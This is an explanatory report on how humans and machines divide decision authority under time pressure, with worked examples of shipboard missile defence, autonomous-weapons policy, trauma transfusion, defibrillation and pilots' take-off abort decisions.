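# Pre-established protocols for time-critical human-machine decisions in combat and emergency medicine

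## What is fixed in advance, and how a decision divides into stages

A pre-established protocol for human-machine decisions is a rule that designers, commanders or clinicians set before an event to define which tasks and powers the human and the machine each have. Such rules matter most when people have only seconds or minutes to act, and so have little time to work out who does what. Examples include a warship's crew with a missile inbound, a headquarters watching a target that will soon move, a trauma team with a patient who is losing blood, and a bystander holding a defibrillator. In each case, a machine can sense or calculate faster than the people, but the people are responsible for the result.

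### The four stages of a decision

Human factors research, the study of how people work with technology, usually begins by dividing a decision into stages. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes four. Information acquisition gathers data, such as a radar sweep or a blood-pressure reading. Information analysis turns the data into an assessment and a prediction. Decision and action selection chooses a course of action, and action implementation carries it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a machine may gather nearly all the data while a person makes the choice.

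Armed forces know a similar sequence as the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide, act. The American strategist John Boyd devised it to explain how one side can disrupt the other's decisions. Three NASA engineers, Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, matched the two schemes stage for stage in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* (2003) while designing flight software for a crewed spacecraft. They kept Boyd's terms because his loop includes feedback and implicit control, which the four-stage model lacks. Feedback means that a decision may send people back to observe again instead of leading to action. Implicit control is a background process that follows standing instructions until someone intervenes, as a spacecraft's guidance system does. A default action, which a system takes when the human does not respond in time, is a standing instruction of this kind.

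The middle stages match less closely than they seem to. The *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) places the creation of courses of action under "decide". The NASA scales place the list of options under "orient" and limit "decide" to ranking them. This difference matters for a protocol because if the machine draws up the list and the officer picks from it, the officer formally decides, but an option that the software left out will probably never come up.

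A machine's errors also do more harm at some stages than at others. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) reports that automation that only gathers or analyses information can improve on unaided human performance even when it is right as little as 70 percent of the time. Automated decisions and actions depend more on whether people trust the machine to the right degree, because people must comply or refuse and have less information for making their own judgment.

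Some specialists doubt that people in real control rooms behave in stages. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a commentary by the researcher David Kaber, agreed with him that models based on human information processing may fail to describe operators in complex systems. This is a fair objection to using the stages to predict behaviour, but a weaker one to using them as a checklist of what a protocol has to cover.

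### From informing to acting

The engineer Thomas Sheridan's scale of automation runs from 1, where the computer gives no help, to 10, where it decides everything and ignores the human. Proud and colleagues noticed that the scale combines two questions, who makes the choice (levels 2 to 4) and how the choice turns into action (levels 5 to 9). They instead wrote four eight-level scales, one for each part of Boyd's loop, and warned that level 5 for acting does not have the same costs or training needs as level 5 for orienting.

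For most purposes four arrangements are enough. What separates them most sharply is the effect of silence.

| Arrangement | What the machine does | If the human says nothing | Sheridan's scale | NASA scale for "act" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Gathers, sorts and displays data | Nothing happens | No clear place | 1–2 |
| Recommends | Proposes one or more options, and may carry one out on approval | Nothing happens | 2–5 | 1–3 |
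| Acts unless vetoed | Announces an action and waits for a limited time | The action goes ahead | 6 | 4–5 |
| Acts and reports | Acts, then tells the human, who may be able to stop or reverse the action | The action has already begun | 7 (at 8 and 9 the report becomes optional) | 6–7 |

Military writing describes this in terms of a loop. A human "in the loop" must approve each action, a human "on the loop" supervises and can intervene, and a human "out of the loop" can do neither. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches "in the loop" with what the US Department of Defense calls semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and "on the loop" with operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The Department's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding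 and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts the supervised kind as autonomous because such a weapon can select and engage targets without further input. US policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people think it does; *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) calls the requirement a myth.

The phrases also don't make clear the default, which is what happens if the human does not respond. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch applied research institute TNO, extends the NASA scales to crews who supervise several uncrewed naval boats. It labels its level 4 "in the loop", yet at that level the machine proceeds with its own proposal if the human has not picked a task within a set time. Its human-approved execution mode likewise runs either on explicit approval or when a visible countdown expires. An admiral who hears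 "human-approved" could reasonably assume that silence stops the action, so a protocol has to state the default explicitly.

One also can't tell from the hardware how people and machines divide a decision. Anduril's Altius drone can run a whole mission by itself, Just Security reports, but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final call on each engagement. Design and operating procedure limit the drone to a smaller role than its software could handle.

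### A missile

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 24 kilometres away, closing at 300 metres per second. It will hit in 80 seconds. The ship's interceptor must leave the launcher at least 25 seconds before impact, so the crew and the machine have 55 seconds for all four stages. For each stage, the protocol must specify the task, who has authority over it, the trigger that starts it, the veto window in which a human can stop it, the default action, and the fallback if the machine fails.

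Information gathering is the easiest stage to set in advance. The protocol authorizes the radar to track any contact that closes faster than a set speed, which is the trigger. Tracking harms nobody, so the protocol needs no veto, and the default is to keep tracking. The fallback is a second sensor and an alarm that immediately alerts the crew if the radar fails.

After ten seconds of steady tracking, the software interprets the data by comparing the contact's speed, height, course and radio identification, then labels the contact hostile, friendly or unknown. The officer has authority to change the label until second 40. If she does nothing, the label stands. When the evidence conflicts or a data source drops out, the label defaults to "unknown", and the protocol bars the machine from engaging an unknown contact on its own.

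At second 40, a hostile label triggers the choice. The software selects an interceptor and announces that it will launch in 15 seconds. The officer can veto the launch or pick another weapon. If the software produces no plan, she chooses from a printed list that the crew has rehearsed. Execution starts at second 55, when the countdown ends and the software launches the interceptor unless she has stopped it. If the launcher jams, authority over the ship's guns passes to the gun crew.

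Whether silence should mean "launch" depends on the losses from each kind of error, which people can weigh far better in harbour than at second 54. Let *p* be the probability that the contact really is a missile, *L* the loss if a missile goes unanswered, and *K* the loss if the ship shoots down something harmless. Launching is the better default when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*K*, that is, when *p* > *K*/(*K* + *L*). If the two losses are equal, the threshold is one half. If the planners count a downed airliner as nine times worse than a hit on the ship, it is 0.9. It is hard to estimate *p* because the planners need its value for exactly those moments when the officer says nothing, and she may be silent because she agrees, is busy with a second contact, or is hurt.

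American rules have set different defaults for different weapons. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive on autonomy, which the Department revised in 2023, allowed human-supervised weapons to select and engage non-human targets in the local defence of crewed bases and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost communications, the directive prohibited it from selecting any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

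### A bleeding patient

Suppose a cyclist with a crushed pelvis arrives at a hospital whose blood bank needs ten minutes to prepare a large transfusion. The thresholds below are for illustration only.

| Stage | Task and authority | Trigger | Veto window and default | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Monitor records pulse and blood pressure; a nurse may correct any reading | Paramedics connect the patient | No veto; the monitor keeps recording | Nurse measures by hand |
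| Interpreting | Software estimates the risk of major bleeding; the team leader may reject the estimate | Systolic pressure under 90 and pulse over 120 | Leader can reject it at any time; otherwise it stays on the screen as unconfirmed | Team works through a paper checklist |
| Choosing | Software recommends a large transfusion; the team leader decides | Risk estimate above 40 percent | 60 seconds to refuse; after that the software alerts the blood bank, which starts to prepare | Any senior nurse may telephone the blood bank |
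| Carrying out | Nurse transfuses on the leader's order | A spoken order | No order, no transfusion | A named second doctor gives the order if the leader cannot |

If no one responds to the alert, preparation goes ahead but the transfusion does not. A false alert makes some extra work for the blood bank and may waste some thawed plasma, whereas a missed one delays the patient's transfusion by ten minutes. The ship's crew has fewer intermediate steps like this. The launcher can turn towards the target early, but a launch cannot be carried out in part.

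Van Tuijn and colleagues apply the same principle to their boats. Safety-critical or escalatory acts go through the countdown, routine manoeuvres happen automatically, and the crew can lock chosen tasks before the mission so that nobody can switch them to automatic mode later. Two naval experts judged the early versions of the design, and two others judged the combined one. The experts preferred different levels of automation for different stages, but four opinions are weak evidence, and Van Tuijn and colleagues say that the claims for the combined design still need full evaluation.

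### Fixed, conditional and improvised roles

"Fixed in advance" and "unchanging" have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. Fixed roles do stay the same for the whole event. On the ship, for example, an officer approves every launch, whatever happens.

Conditional roles change hands under a handover rule, a condition written in advance. Under the ship's protocol, authority to launch might pass to the machine when more than four missiles are inbound and return to the officer when the sky has been clear for a minute. Such a change is called adaptive allocation when the machine makes it and adaptable allocation when the human does. The change itself takes effort. *Teaming up with information agents* (van Diggelen, Jorritsma and van der Vecht, 2021) describes a pattern named phased autonomy, in which a separate handover phase lies between manual and autonomous work,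 and the human keeps some attention on the machine to be ready to take over again. An officer who has stopped watching would regain authority without the knowledge to use it. Van Tuijn and colleagues list a related hazard, mode confusion, in which operators misunderstand who is in control.

People settle improvised roles during the event. An officer who switches the machine to automatic because she sees too many contacts is improvising if no rule specifies when to do so, even though a handover rule would have required the same action. Only fixed and conditional roles are pre-established protocols. Reusable descriptions of such roles are called team design patterns, and a "play" is a rehearsed pattern that a human can call with one short command.

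### Automation bias and meaningful human control

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. The officer may accept a wrong hostile label, or she may overlook a missile because the software never flagged it. The second error is harder to design against, since a veto window opens only when the machine proposes something. The division of stages can also add to the bias. Van Tuijn and colleagues warn that when a machine does most of the observing and orienting, people may rely on it too much and intervene late.

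In this report, meaningful human control is the requirement that people have enough understanding, time and power to influence what a system does and to answer for it. Governments have not agreed on a definition. The United States uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which, Just Security notes, US diplomats described in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting. In November 2026 the parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that they left open whether it will be binding.

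A veto button lets an officer stop a launch if the countdown is long enough, but it doesn't ensure that she understands the situation well enough to decide whether to. At level 7 of the NASA scale for "decide", for example, the computer shows the human a short ranked list without giving the reasons for the ranking, so the officer would have little basis for stopping the launch. The law of war also requires more than correctly identifying the target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that an attacker must avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, which requires judging the surroundings as much as the target.

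### Four tests of a protocol

Investigators first need to know whether people follow the protocol, because a rule that crews ignore under stress cannot explain their results. They can compare logs with the written roles, but they cannot tell from a log whether an officer let the countdown run because she agreed or because she never saw it.

Testing whether the protocol saves time requires comparing teams that use it with similar teams that don't, measured from the first signal to the completed action. Measuring only one stage can mislead, because a machine may interpret the data in two seconds but present a result that takes the officer twenty seconds to understand.

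Decision quality is separate from speed. Better decisions mean that the ship stops more missiles and hits no airliners, and that the hospital's patients survive and blood goes to those who need it.

To study whether people recover when the machine is wrong, researchers have to introduce errors deliberately, such as a false label, a missing alert or a frozen screen, or find them in accident records. They then check whether anyone noticed the error and corrected it in the time that remained.

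## Why decision stages shrink and merge when time is short

A crew with 55 seconds can work through the four stages of a decision in order. With less time, people shorten, merge or skip stages, which is called compression. This happens partly because time runs out, partly because people think differently under pressure, and partly because machines finish their share of the work much faster than people finish theirs.

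### A budget of 30 seconds

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile only 9 kilometres away, closing at 300 metres per second, so that it will hit in 30 seconds. The interceptor in the earlier example had to launch 25 seconds before impact, which is now hardly possible, so the crew uses a shorter-range weapon that needs 12 seconds. All the times below are assumed for illustration.

| Stage | Seconds used | Seconds to impact afterwards | Distance of the missile |
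|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing: the radar confirms a steady track | 4 | 26 | 7.8 km |
| Classification: software and an operator label the contact | 6 | 20 | 6.0 km |
| Authorisation: the officer decides whether to fire | 8 | 12 | 3.6 km |
| Weapon response: the crew aims and fires, and the weapon reaches the missile | 12 | 0 | The weapon has stopped it, or it hits |

The officer has the eight seconds that remain after the other stages (30 − 4 − 6 − 12). If she asks the radar operator one question and the exchange takes five seconds, the missile travels another 1.5 kilometres and she has three seconds left. A second such exchange would take the crew two seconds past the last moment to fire.

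Because the other stages take a fixed time, small changes in detection range have a large effect on the time left for authorisation. If the radar detects the missile at 18 kilometres, the total time doubles to 60 seconds, but the officer's time to authorise rises from 8 seconds to 38. At 7 kilometres, she has just over one second.

The crew can also gain time by overlapping stages. If aiming takes five of the weapon's 12 seconds, and the crew aims while the operator classifies the contact, the officer has 13 seconds to decide instead of eight. Aiming early does little harm, since the crew can always point the weapon somewhere else. Skipping authorisation would save more time but would remove the officer's chance to catch a wrong classification.

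American officers described similar margins in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen fired anti-ship ballistic missiles at merchant ships and warships. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, which reproduces a CBS television report, the captain of the destroyer USS Mason said his crew could see such a missile one to two minutes out, and he had 9 to 15 seconds to choose what to do. By those figures, his decision took at most a quarter of the warning time. The figures are his estimates from an interview, not logged measurements.

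### The patient's clock

In cardiac arrest, the time limit comes from the body. During ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that an electric shock can stop, the heart pumps no blood. *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* (Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,723 Dutch patients whose collapse somebody had witnessed. The first shock ended the fibrillation in 93 percent of patients who received it within six minutes of the emergency call, and in 75 percent of those who waited more than 16 minutes. Each extra minute was associated with a 6 percent relative decrease in the probability of leaving hospital alive. If that rate held steady, a ten-minute delay would reduce a patient's chances of survival to about 54 percent of what they would have been without it.

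*Hands-On Defibrillation Skills of Pediatric Acute Care Providers* repeats an older estimate that survival falls by 7 to 10 percent for each minute without a shock, but by only 3 to 4 percent per minute if someone performs cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). CPR therefore gains time for the patient, much as a longer-range radar does for the ship.

For severe bleeding, *Every Minute Counts* (Meyer, Vincent and colleagues, 2017) timed the stages separately in 680 patients at 12 North American trauma centres. Doctors took a median of 9 minutes after a patient's arrival to call for a large transfusion, and the first container of blood took another 8 minutes to reach the bedside. Recognising the need and deciding to act took about as long as delivery. After adjustment for injury severity and other factors, each extra minute of delivery was associated with 5 percent higher odds of death. The estimate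 for each extra minute before the call was 3 to 4 percent, but this could have been due to chance. The study can't show whether saving a minute in deciding helps less than saving one in delivery. *Time to early resuscitative intervention association with mortality in trauma patients*, a separate analysis of 1,504 matched patients, found 2 percent higher odds of death within 30 days for each minute's delay in early resuscitation.

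Comparisons like these are hard to interpret because doctors treat the sickest patients first and most aggressively. In the data from Meyer and colleagues, patients who died within a day had received more fluid and blood in their first half hour than those who lived. This could make fast treatment look less useful than it is. Evidence from drug trials avoids much of the problem. Gayet-Ageron, Prieto-Merino and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of treatment delay on the effectiveness and safety of antifibrinolytics*, combined two randomised trials of tranexamic acid, a drug that slows the breakdown of blood clots, with a total of 40,138 patients. They estimated that immediate treatment raised the odds of not bleeding to death by 72 percent. The benefit shrank by about a tenth for every 15 minutes of delay and had disappeared by three hours. The delays were not randomised, but the researchers could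 compare patients treated late with others who received a placebo equally late.

The evidence for giving blood before patients reach hospital is less settled. The review *Prehospital transfusion strategies in haemorrhagic shock* cites a study of 502 American combat casualties in which transfusion within 36 minutes of injury was associated with a death rate about one quarter as high over the next 24 hours. But *Characteristics of traumatic major haemorrhage in a tertiary trauma center* calls the trial evidence for early transfusion inconclusive.

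On any of these figures, a five-second question does a patient very little harm, but it could make the ship miss its only shot. A trauma team has time to talk, as long as it doesn't talk for minutes.

### Deciding on less evidence

Psychologists often use evidence-accumulation models to describe quick decisions. In these models, a person takes in pieces of evidence one at a time, each favouring one of two answers, and decides when the total for one answer reaches a threshold. A lower threshold makes the decision faster but also makes it more likely that a few misleading pieces will settle it.

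Suppose an officer receives one clue per second about a contact, each clue independently points to the truth 70 percent of the time, and she starts with no reason to favour either answer. If she waits until one answer leads by three clues, she will be right 93 percent of the time and will need 6.4 seconds on average. If she waits for a lead of two, she will be right 84 percent of the time and will need 3.4 seconds on average. If she acts on the first clue, she will be right 70 percent of the time and will need one second. With eight seconds available, she can usually wait for a lead of three. If she spends five of those seconds in a conversation, the remaining three are usually too few to reach that lead, unless the answer she got gave her as much evidence as several clues.

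*Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) summarises the prediction that when time is limited, the threshold may fall, and decisions become faster and possibly less accurate. The idea that people add up evidence over time has fair but uneven support outside the laboratory. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of research on behaviour in traffic, found seven publications that compared accumulation with a simpler rule, in which people react as soon as a signal, such as an approaching car, passes a fixed level. Five favoured accumulation, one found a partial improvement and one favoured the simpler rule. The models differed in so many other ways that the review claims no general advantage for accumulation. These comparisons also test whether people add up evidence, not whether a deadline makes them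 accept less of it.

Some researchers think that the threshold also falls during a single decision, as the deadline approaches. *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016) found strong evidence for a changing threshold in an experiment where people had to detect the movement of a canoe. A changing threshold fitted every participant better than a constant one. Behavioural evidence from other experiments is weaker. In earlier studies with other tasks, such as judging moving dots, the fitted threshold barely fell, possibly because people who must answer very quickly don't have time to lower it.

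People also consider less information when time is short. In the experiments in *Heuristic Satisficing Inferential Decision Making in Human and Robot Active Perception* (2023), participants made decisions from several features under no, moderate or intense time pressure. As the pressure rose, they switched to simpler rules that used fewer features, and under intense pressure the rule that best described their choices used only two. They gave up information to meet the deadline, which is sensible if the remaining features are the right ones.

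Stress makes this less certain. In a literature review that leads to planning guidelines for human-machine teams, Neerincx and colleagues report that under stress, attention narrows to the most noticeable cues, memory suffers, and people consider fewer alternatives and hold on to their first choice. Stress can begin when people merely expect to be short of time. Groups also tend to seek quick agreement instead of comparing the options. For the officer on the ship, the most noticeable cue, such as a flashing hostile label, may not be the most informative, and a less noticeable cue that points the other way, such as a steady climb, is easy to miss.

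### Recognition in place of comparison

Experts can also shorten a decision by recognising a familiar kind of situation. In the 1980s the American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders about difficult incidents and found that they seldom compared options. A commander would recognise a fire as one of a familiar kind, and so have a sense of what to watch, what would happen next and what crews usually did. He then imagined carrying out the usual action. If he foresaw a problem, he adjusted the plan or moved on to another, and he acted on the first one that seemed workable. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. Interpretation and choice largely merge, because knowing what kind of fire it is already suggests what to do.

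The model fits what many experts say about their work, although interviews after the event can't fully establish what they were thinking at the time. It also makes clear that the step most at risk is imagining how the action will play out, which takes longer than recognition. Recognition can take only a moment, so an officer with three seconds may recognize the situation but not have time to imagine the outcome, and she would then act on a resemblance she hasn't checked.

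Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had been much more sceptical about expert intuition, agreed in 2009 on when people should trust it. The situation must have regular patterns, and the expert needs enough practice and feedback to learn them. A paramedic who sees hundreds of patients a year, and soon finds out which ones deteriorated, probably meets both conditions. A naval officer may never have faced a real missile, and her exercises teach her only the patterns their designers included. An enemy who knows those patterns can also imitate a harmless one.

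Recognition is most likely to mislead people when a rare event looks like a common one, or when the signs keep changing. In *Now you see it, now you don't*, Clewley and Nixon (2021) tested 65 airline pilots on events that ranged from typical to untypical, with a focus on faults that come and go. They found that such instability amplifies the effect of typicality. A ship's crew could face the same difficulty if a contact's identification signal kept dropping out. The protocol in the earlier example labels such a contact "unknown", which at least stops the crew from treating a broken pattern as a familiar one.

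### Coordination costs more when people are busiest

The officer had time to ask the radar operator a question because there was only one missile. With three missiles, a five-second exchange about each would take 15 seconds, nearly twice the time the officer has for authorisation.

Woods and Patterson (2000), in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, describe a pattern they call escalation. One fault causes others, so operators have more to monitor and more explanations to consider. They also need knowledge from other people and must tell more people what is happening. Working with a machine adds to the load at the same time, because someone has to read its messages, set it up or find out what it is doing. Operators respond by communicating less and abandoning some of their equipment.

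Their main example is a hydraulic fluid leak that mission control noticed a few minutes after a space shuttle launch. The controllers had to decide immediately whether to abort the ascent. They quickly calculated that the leak was below an abort limit set before the flight, so the shuttle continued to orbit. Because the limit was already set, they didn't have to debate during the ascent how much leakage was tolerable. They also worked on shared audio channels, so other teams could hear about the leak without being called. But the limit only settled whether to abort. The team still had to decide in what order to shut down the power units, and later had to meet with the engineers about a planned docking with the Mir space station.

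Machines that work well on quiet days can fail under these conditions. Woods and Patterson borrow the term "clumsy automation" for systems that save effort when there is little to do and add work when there is a lot. They describe diagnostic programs that worked out a solution alone and then explained it. By then, operators were already testing their own ideas and watching for new faults. They had to stop to fit the explanation together with everything else on their screens, and many ignored the program instead. Because operators find ways around such a system when they are busy, designers may never learn that it failed.

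This account is based on case studies and observation, and none of them measured how quickly the work of coordinating grows with workload. But it implies that testing a protocol on routine cases will show little about how it will perform in a crisis, because the extra work appears only when several things go wrong together.

### Machine speed and the human share

Software can speed up gathering and interpreting information much more than it can speed up human judgment. In principle, this gives the person deciding more time. If better software cuts sensing and classification on the ship from 10 seconds to 2, the officer's time to decide doubles from 8 seconds to 16.

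A commander gets the time that software saves only if her organisation leaves it to her. Suppose that analysts need 50 minutes to gather and interpret information about a possible target, and she then takes ten minutes to decide. Her decision takes up one sixth of the hour. If software does the analysts' work in one minute, she still needs ten, but that is now 91 percent of the total, and she looks like the cause of the delay. The software could also supply 60 proposals an hour. If her superiors want all of them reviewed, she has one minute for each. Target volumes in recent wars have increased this kind of pressure.

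Speed is part of the problem, but the software may also leave no one with the knowledge the analysts had. In their 50 minutes, they learned, for example, which source was unreliable and which explanation to reject, and the commander could ask them. Without those answers, she can still refuse a proposal, but she has less to base a refusal on, and her part in the decision can shrink to approving proposals.

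An opinion article in The Cipher Brief claims that AI can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing but doesn't speed up the human decision. It gives no measurements of either. More usefully, it argues that a human reviewer who repeats the machine's work loses most of the time saved, but that there seems to be little reason to have a reviewer who doesn't. However, checking a conclusion can take much less time than reaching it, and a reviewer may know something the software doesn't, such as that an aid convoy changed its route that morning. The article accepts that reviewers in some settings catch errors that machines are badly placed to notice. A protocol can make such checks more likely by naming one or two facts that the reviewer must confirm independently, since a general instruction to "review" leaves her to spend time working out what to check.

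### Who sets the deadline

Some deadlines come from the situation and others from the organisation's own decisions, but people often justify a short decision by saying that the situation demands it. Woods and Patterson mention a related distinction between self-paced and externally paced work. For a protocol, it also helps to identify what sets the pace.

| Source of the deadline | Example | What could lengthen it |
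|---|---|---|
| Physics or physiology | A missile in flight; a heart in fibrillation | Earlier detection; CPR |
| An adversary | An attack that follows a scouting drone | Advance warning; better protection |
| Policy | A target time for delivering blood; the length of a veto countdown | A different rule |
| Volume of machine output | A queue of proposed targets or alerts | Fewer proposals; more reviewers |

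Physical deadlines are the hardest to change once an event has begun, but planners can often change them beforehand. A rear admiral told CBS that his ships in the Red Sea would detect a Houthi surveillance drone and then face an attack five or ten minutes later, according to Rev's transcript. A crew that knows this pattern can spend those minutes checking which aircraft are nearby and who has authority to fire. The captain still has only seconds once the missile appears, but has less to find out in that time.

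Medical deadlines often reflect both physiology and policy. Stieglis and colleagues propose a target of six minutes from emergency call to first shock, though in their data shock success declines gradually, with no sudden drop at six minutes. Health services need a target like this to decide where to put defibrillators. A target can also be too long. American guidelines, based on expert opinion, called for blood to arrive within 15 minutes of the request, but Meyer and colleagues concluded that even 10 to 15 minutes may be too long for many patients.

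Adversaries create the most disputed deadlines. The Cipher Brief argues that if an enemy lets machines decide without human approval, a side that keeps human review may lose because of it. Its main evidence comes from computer security, where, according to an industry tracker, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack fell from about a year in 2021 to less than a day in 2026. The argument is strong for defence against an incoming attack but much weaker for attacks that one's own side plans. A headquarters that wants to strike a building can usually take another ten minutes, because the building will stay where it is however fast the enemy's software is. A mobile rocket launcher falls in between, because it may leave or it may fire first, and these two possibilities justify very different amounts of haste.

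Deadlines set by the pace of machine output are the easiest to mistake for unavoidable ones. The commander with 60 proposals an hour has one minute for each only because the software produces them that fast. One way to test a deadline is to ask what would happen if she took twice as long. If a missile would hit the ship, the deadline is unavoidable. If the queue would grow, her superiors can slow the software down or add reviewers.

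A deadline that someone chose can make people simplify their decisions as much as one imposed by the situation. Participants in *Heuristic Satisficing Inferential Decision Making in Human and Robot Active Perception* were in no danger, but under a time limit set by the experimenters they cut the features they considered to two. A designer who gives an officer 15 seconds to veto an action that could safely wait a minute may cause the same simplification.

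## The arguments for and against fixing roles in advance

If a ship's crew settles in harbour who can authorise a launch, an officer with eight seconds to respond to an inbound missile doesn't lose five of them finding out whether the decision is hers. Fixed roles save the most time when people are busiest. The engineer William Rouse, who studied automated help for pilots from the 1970s, observed that people who most need a machine's help have the least attention to spare for it. If they had time to instruct and monitor the machine, they could probably do the task with little or no help. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, uses Rouse's observation to question whether a human should always decide when a machine takes over.

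Fixed roles also make partners easier to predict, which matters in fast work because people may have no time to recover from a surprise. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers 14 principles for designing joint activity, meaning work that more than one person or machine contributes to. Under two of them, users should be able to predict what the automation will do next, and the display should show its current mode and what will change it. The principles draw on 120 articles and comments from 21 practitioners, but Jalaeian and colleagues say they still need empirical evaluation.

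Collision avoidance between airliners depends on this kind of predictability. When two aircraft come too close, their onboard systems coordinate so that one is advised to climb and the other to descend, and each crew should respond within five seconds. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with such systems collided over southern Germany. Inagaki (2005) recounts in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* that one crew descended as advised, but the other also descended, against its system's advice to climb. The first crew's descent was safe only if the second crew also followed its advice.

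A crew can rehearse a division of work only if it knows the division in advance. Neerincx and colleagues recommend training in which teams practise prepared routines under stress and heavy workload. They draw on the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. A crew that has rehearsed a countdown can respond to it by rule instead of having to work out what it means for the first time.

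A more ambitious argument is that fixing roles lets people use their judgement while they still have time. Söffker and Shyshova (2025), in *Reliability or ethics*, list four phases in which people influence a decision, from months before the event to the final seconds: when they set the criteria, train the software, fine-tune it and decide on the spot. On this view, even a fully automated decision contains a good deal of human judgement. The planners who weighed a downed airliner against a hit on the ship used such judgement. However, they were judging a whole class of contacts, and the officer judging a single contact may notice something about it that they never considered. Söffker and Shyshova accept that researchers still have to work out how much the earlier influence should count.

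### When discussion costs more than it gains

Whether a team should settle its roles during the event depends on how much the discussion improves the decision and how often it makes the team late. The following figures are assumptions for illustration. Suppose that a team with fixed roles makes the wrong decision in 10 percent of cases, and a team that first agrees who is best placed to decide makes it in 4 percent. Call these error rates *e_f* and *e_n*, and let *m* be the chance that the discussion makes the team miss its deadline. If a missed deadline is as bad as a wrong decision, the team that negotiates fails in a share *m* + (1 − *m*)*e_n* of cases, and the team with fixed roles fails in a share *e_f*. Negotiation is therefore worse when

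*m* > (*e_f* − *e_n*)/(1 − *e_n*).

With the assumed rates, the threshold is 0.06/0.96, or 6.25 percent. Even if discussion cuts wrong decisions by more than half, it does net harm when it makes the team late in more than 1 in 16 cases.

If a missed deadline is *D* times as bad as a wrong decision, *D* replaces the 1 in the denominator. The table shows how far the threshold moves when one assumption changes.

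| Changed assumption | *e_f* | *e_n* | Negotiation is worse if *m* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 4% | 6.25% |
| Haste makes the discussion less useful | 10% | 8% | 2.2% |
| The fixed roles suit the situation badly | 30% | 4% | 27.1% |
| A missed deadline is ten times as bad as a wrong decision | 10% | 4% | 0.6% |
| A missed deadline is half as bad as a wrong decision | 10% | 4% | 13.0% |
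| The team with fixed roles is also late in 2% of cases | 10% | 4% | 8.1% |

A question that takes five of the officer's eight seconds could easily make her late more than once in 16 attempts. A trauma team, however, can usually talk for half a minute without missing a deadline. The same formula therefore tends to favour fixed roles on the ship and conversation in the hospital.

This can reverse when one loss is much worse than the other. If every wrong decision on the ship meant a downed airliner, and the planners judged that nine times worse than a hit on the ship, the threshold would rise to 84 percent. The officer should then ask her question even if she will probably miss the chance to fire.

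Planners also need realistic error rates, which can change with the deadline. Söffker and Shyshova report an experiment in which people identified objects in road traffic. With eight seconds, people working alone erred in 15 percent of cases, and people who checked objects that a program had already marked erred in 19 percent. If a fixed protocol requires the program to go first, and a discussion would have led the team to work without it, the threshold is 4.7 percent. With ten seconds, however, people alone erred in 38 percent of cases and people who checked the program's marks in 18 percent, so the fixed protocol would be better even if the discussion took no time. The experiment did not test negotiation, and people working alone oddly did much worse with two extra seconds. Planners who borrow an error rate from a test with a different deadline could easily choose the wrong protocol.

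### Continue or abort

Airline pilots already follow a strict protocol for one decision of this kind. Each take-off has a speed called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway length and other conditions. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot aborts the take-off. If it fails at or above V1, the pilot continues, climbs and makes an emergency landing. Pilots often call V1 the "decision speed", but Code7700's *Rejected Takeoff Authority* (2019) argues that "action speed" would be more accurate. US regulations define V1 as the highest speed at which the pilot must take the first action to stop, such as braking, so she must have decided by then.

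The rule is simple but hard to apply. Inagaki divides the work into four tasks that the pilot must complete in one or two seconds: recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether it justifies stopping, and pull back the throttles. He built a probability model to determine who should have authority during that time.

The model starts when a sensor signals an engine failure and alerts the pilot. The sensor may be wrong. The pilot may also misread the situation, because a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms, or hesitate because she can't tell whether the alert is true. Each wrong or late decision causes a loss that depends on the circumstances. Inagaki then compares the expected loss after an alert when the pilot has authority with the expected loss when the computer has it. The expected loss is the sum of the losses from each possible outcome, each multiplied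 by its probability.

For illustration, suppose that one alert in ten is false and that the computer stops the aircraft at every alert below V1. The pilot checks her instruments and recognises nine out of ten false alerts, but in one alert out of 50 she hesitates and brakes late. At low speed, an unnecessary stop causes a loss of 1 unit, and braking late adds no loss because plenty of runway remains. The computer's expected loss per alert is 0.1 and the pilot's is about 0.01. Close to V1, an unnecessary stop is more dangerous and causes a loss of 5, while braking late sends the aircraft off the end of the runway and causes a loss of 100. The computer's expected loss per alert rises to 0.5 and the pilot's to about 2.

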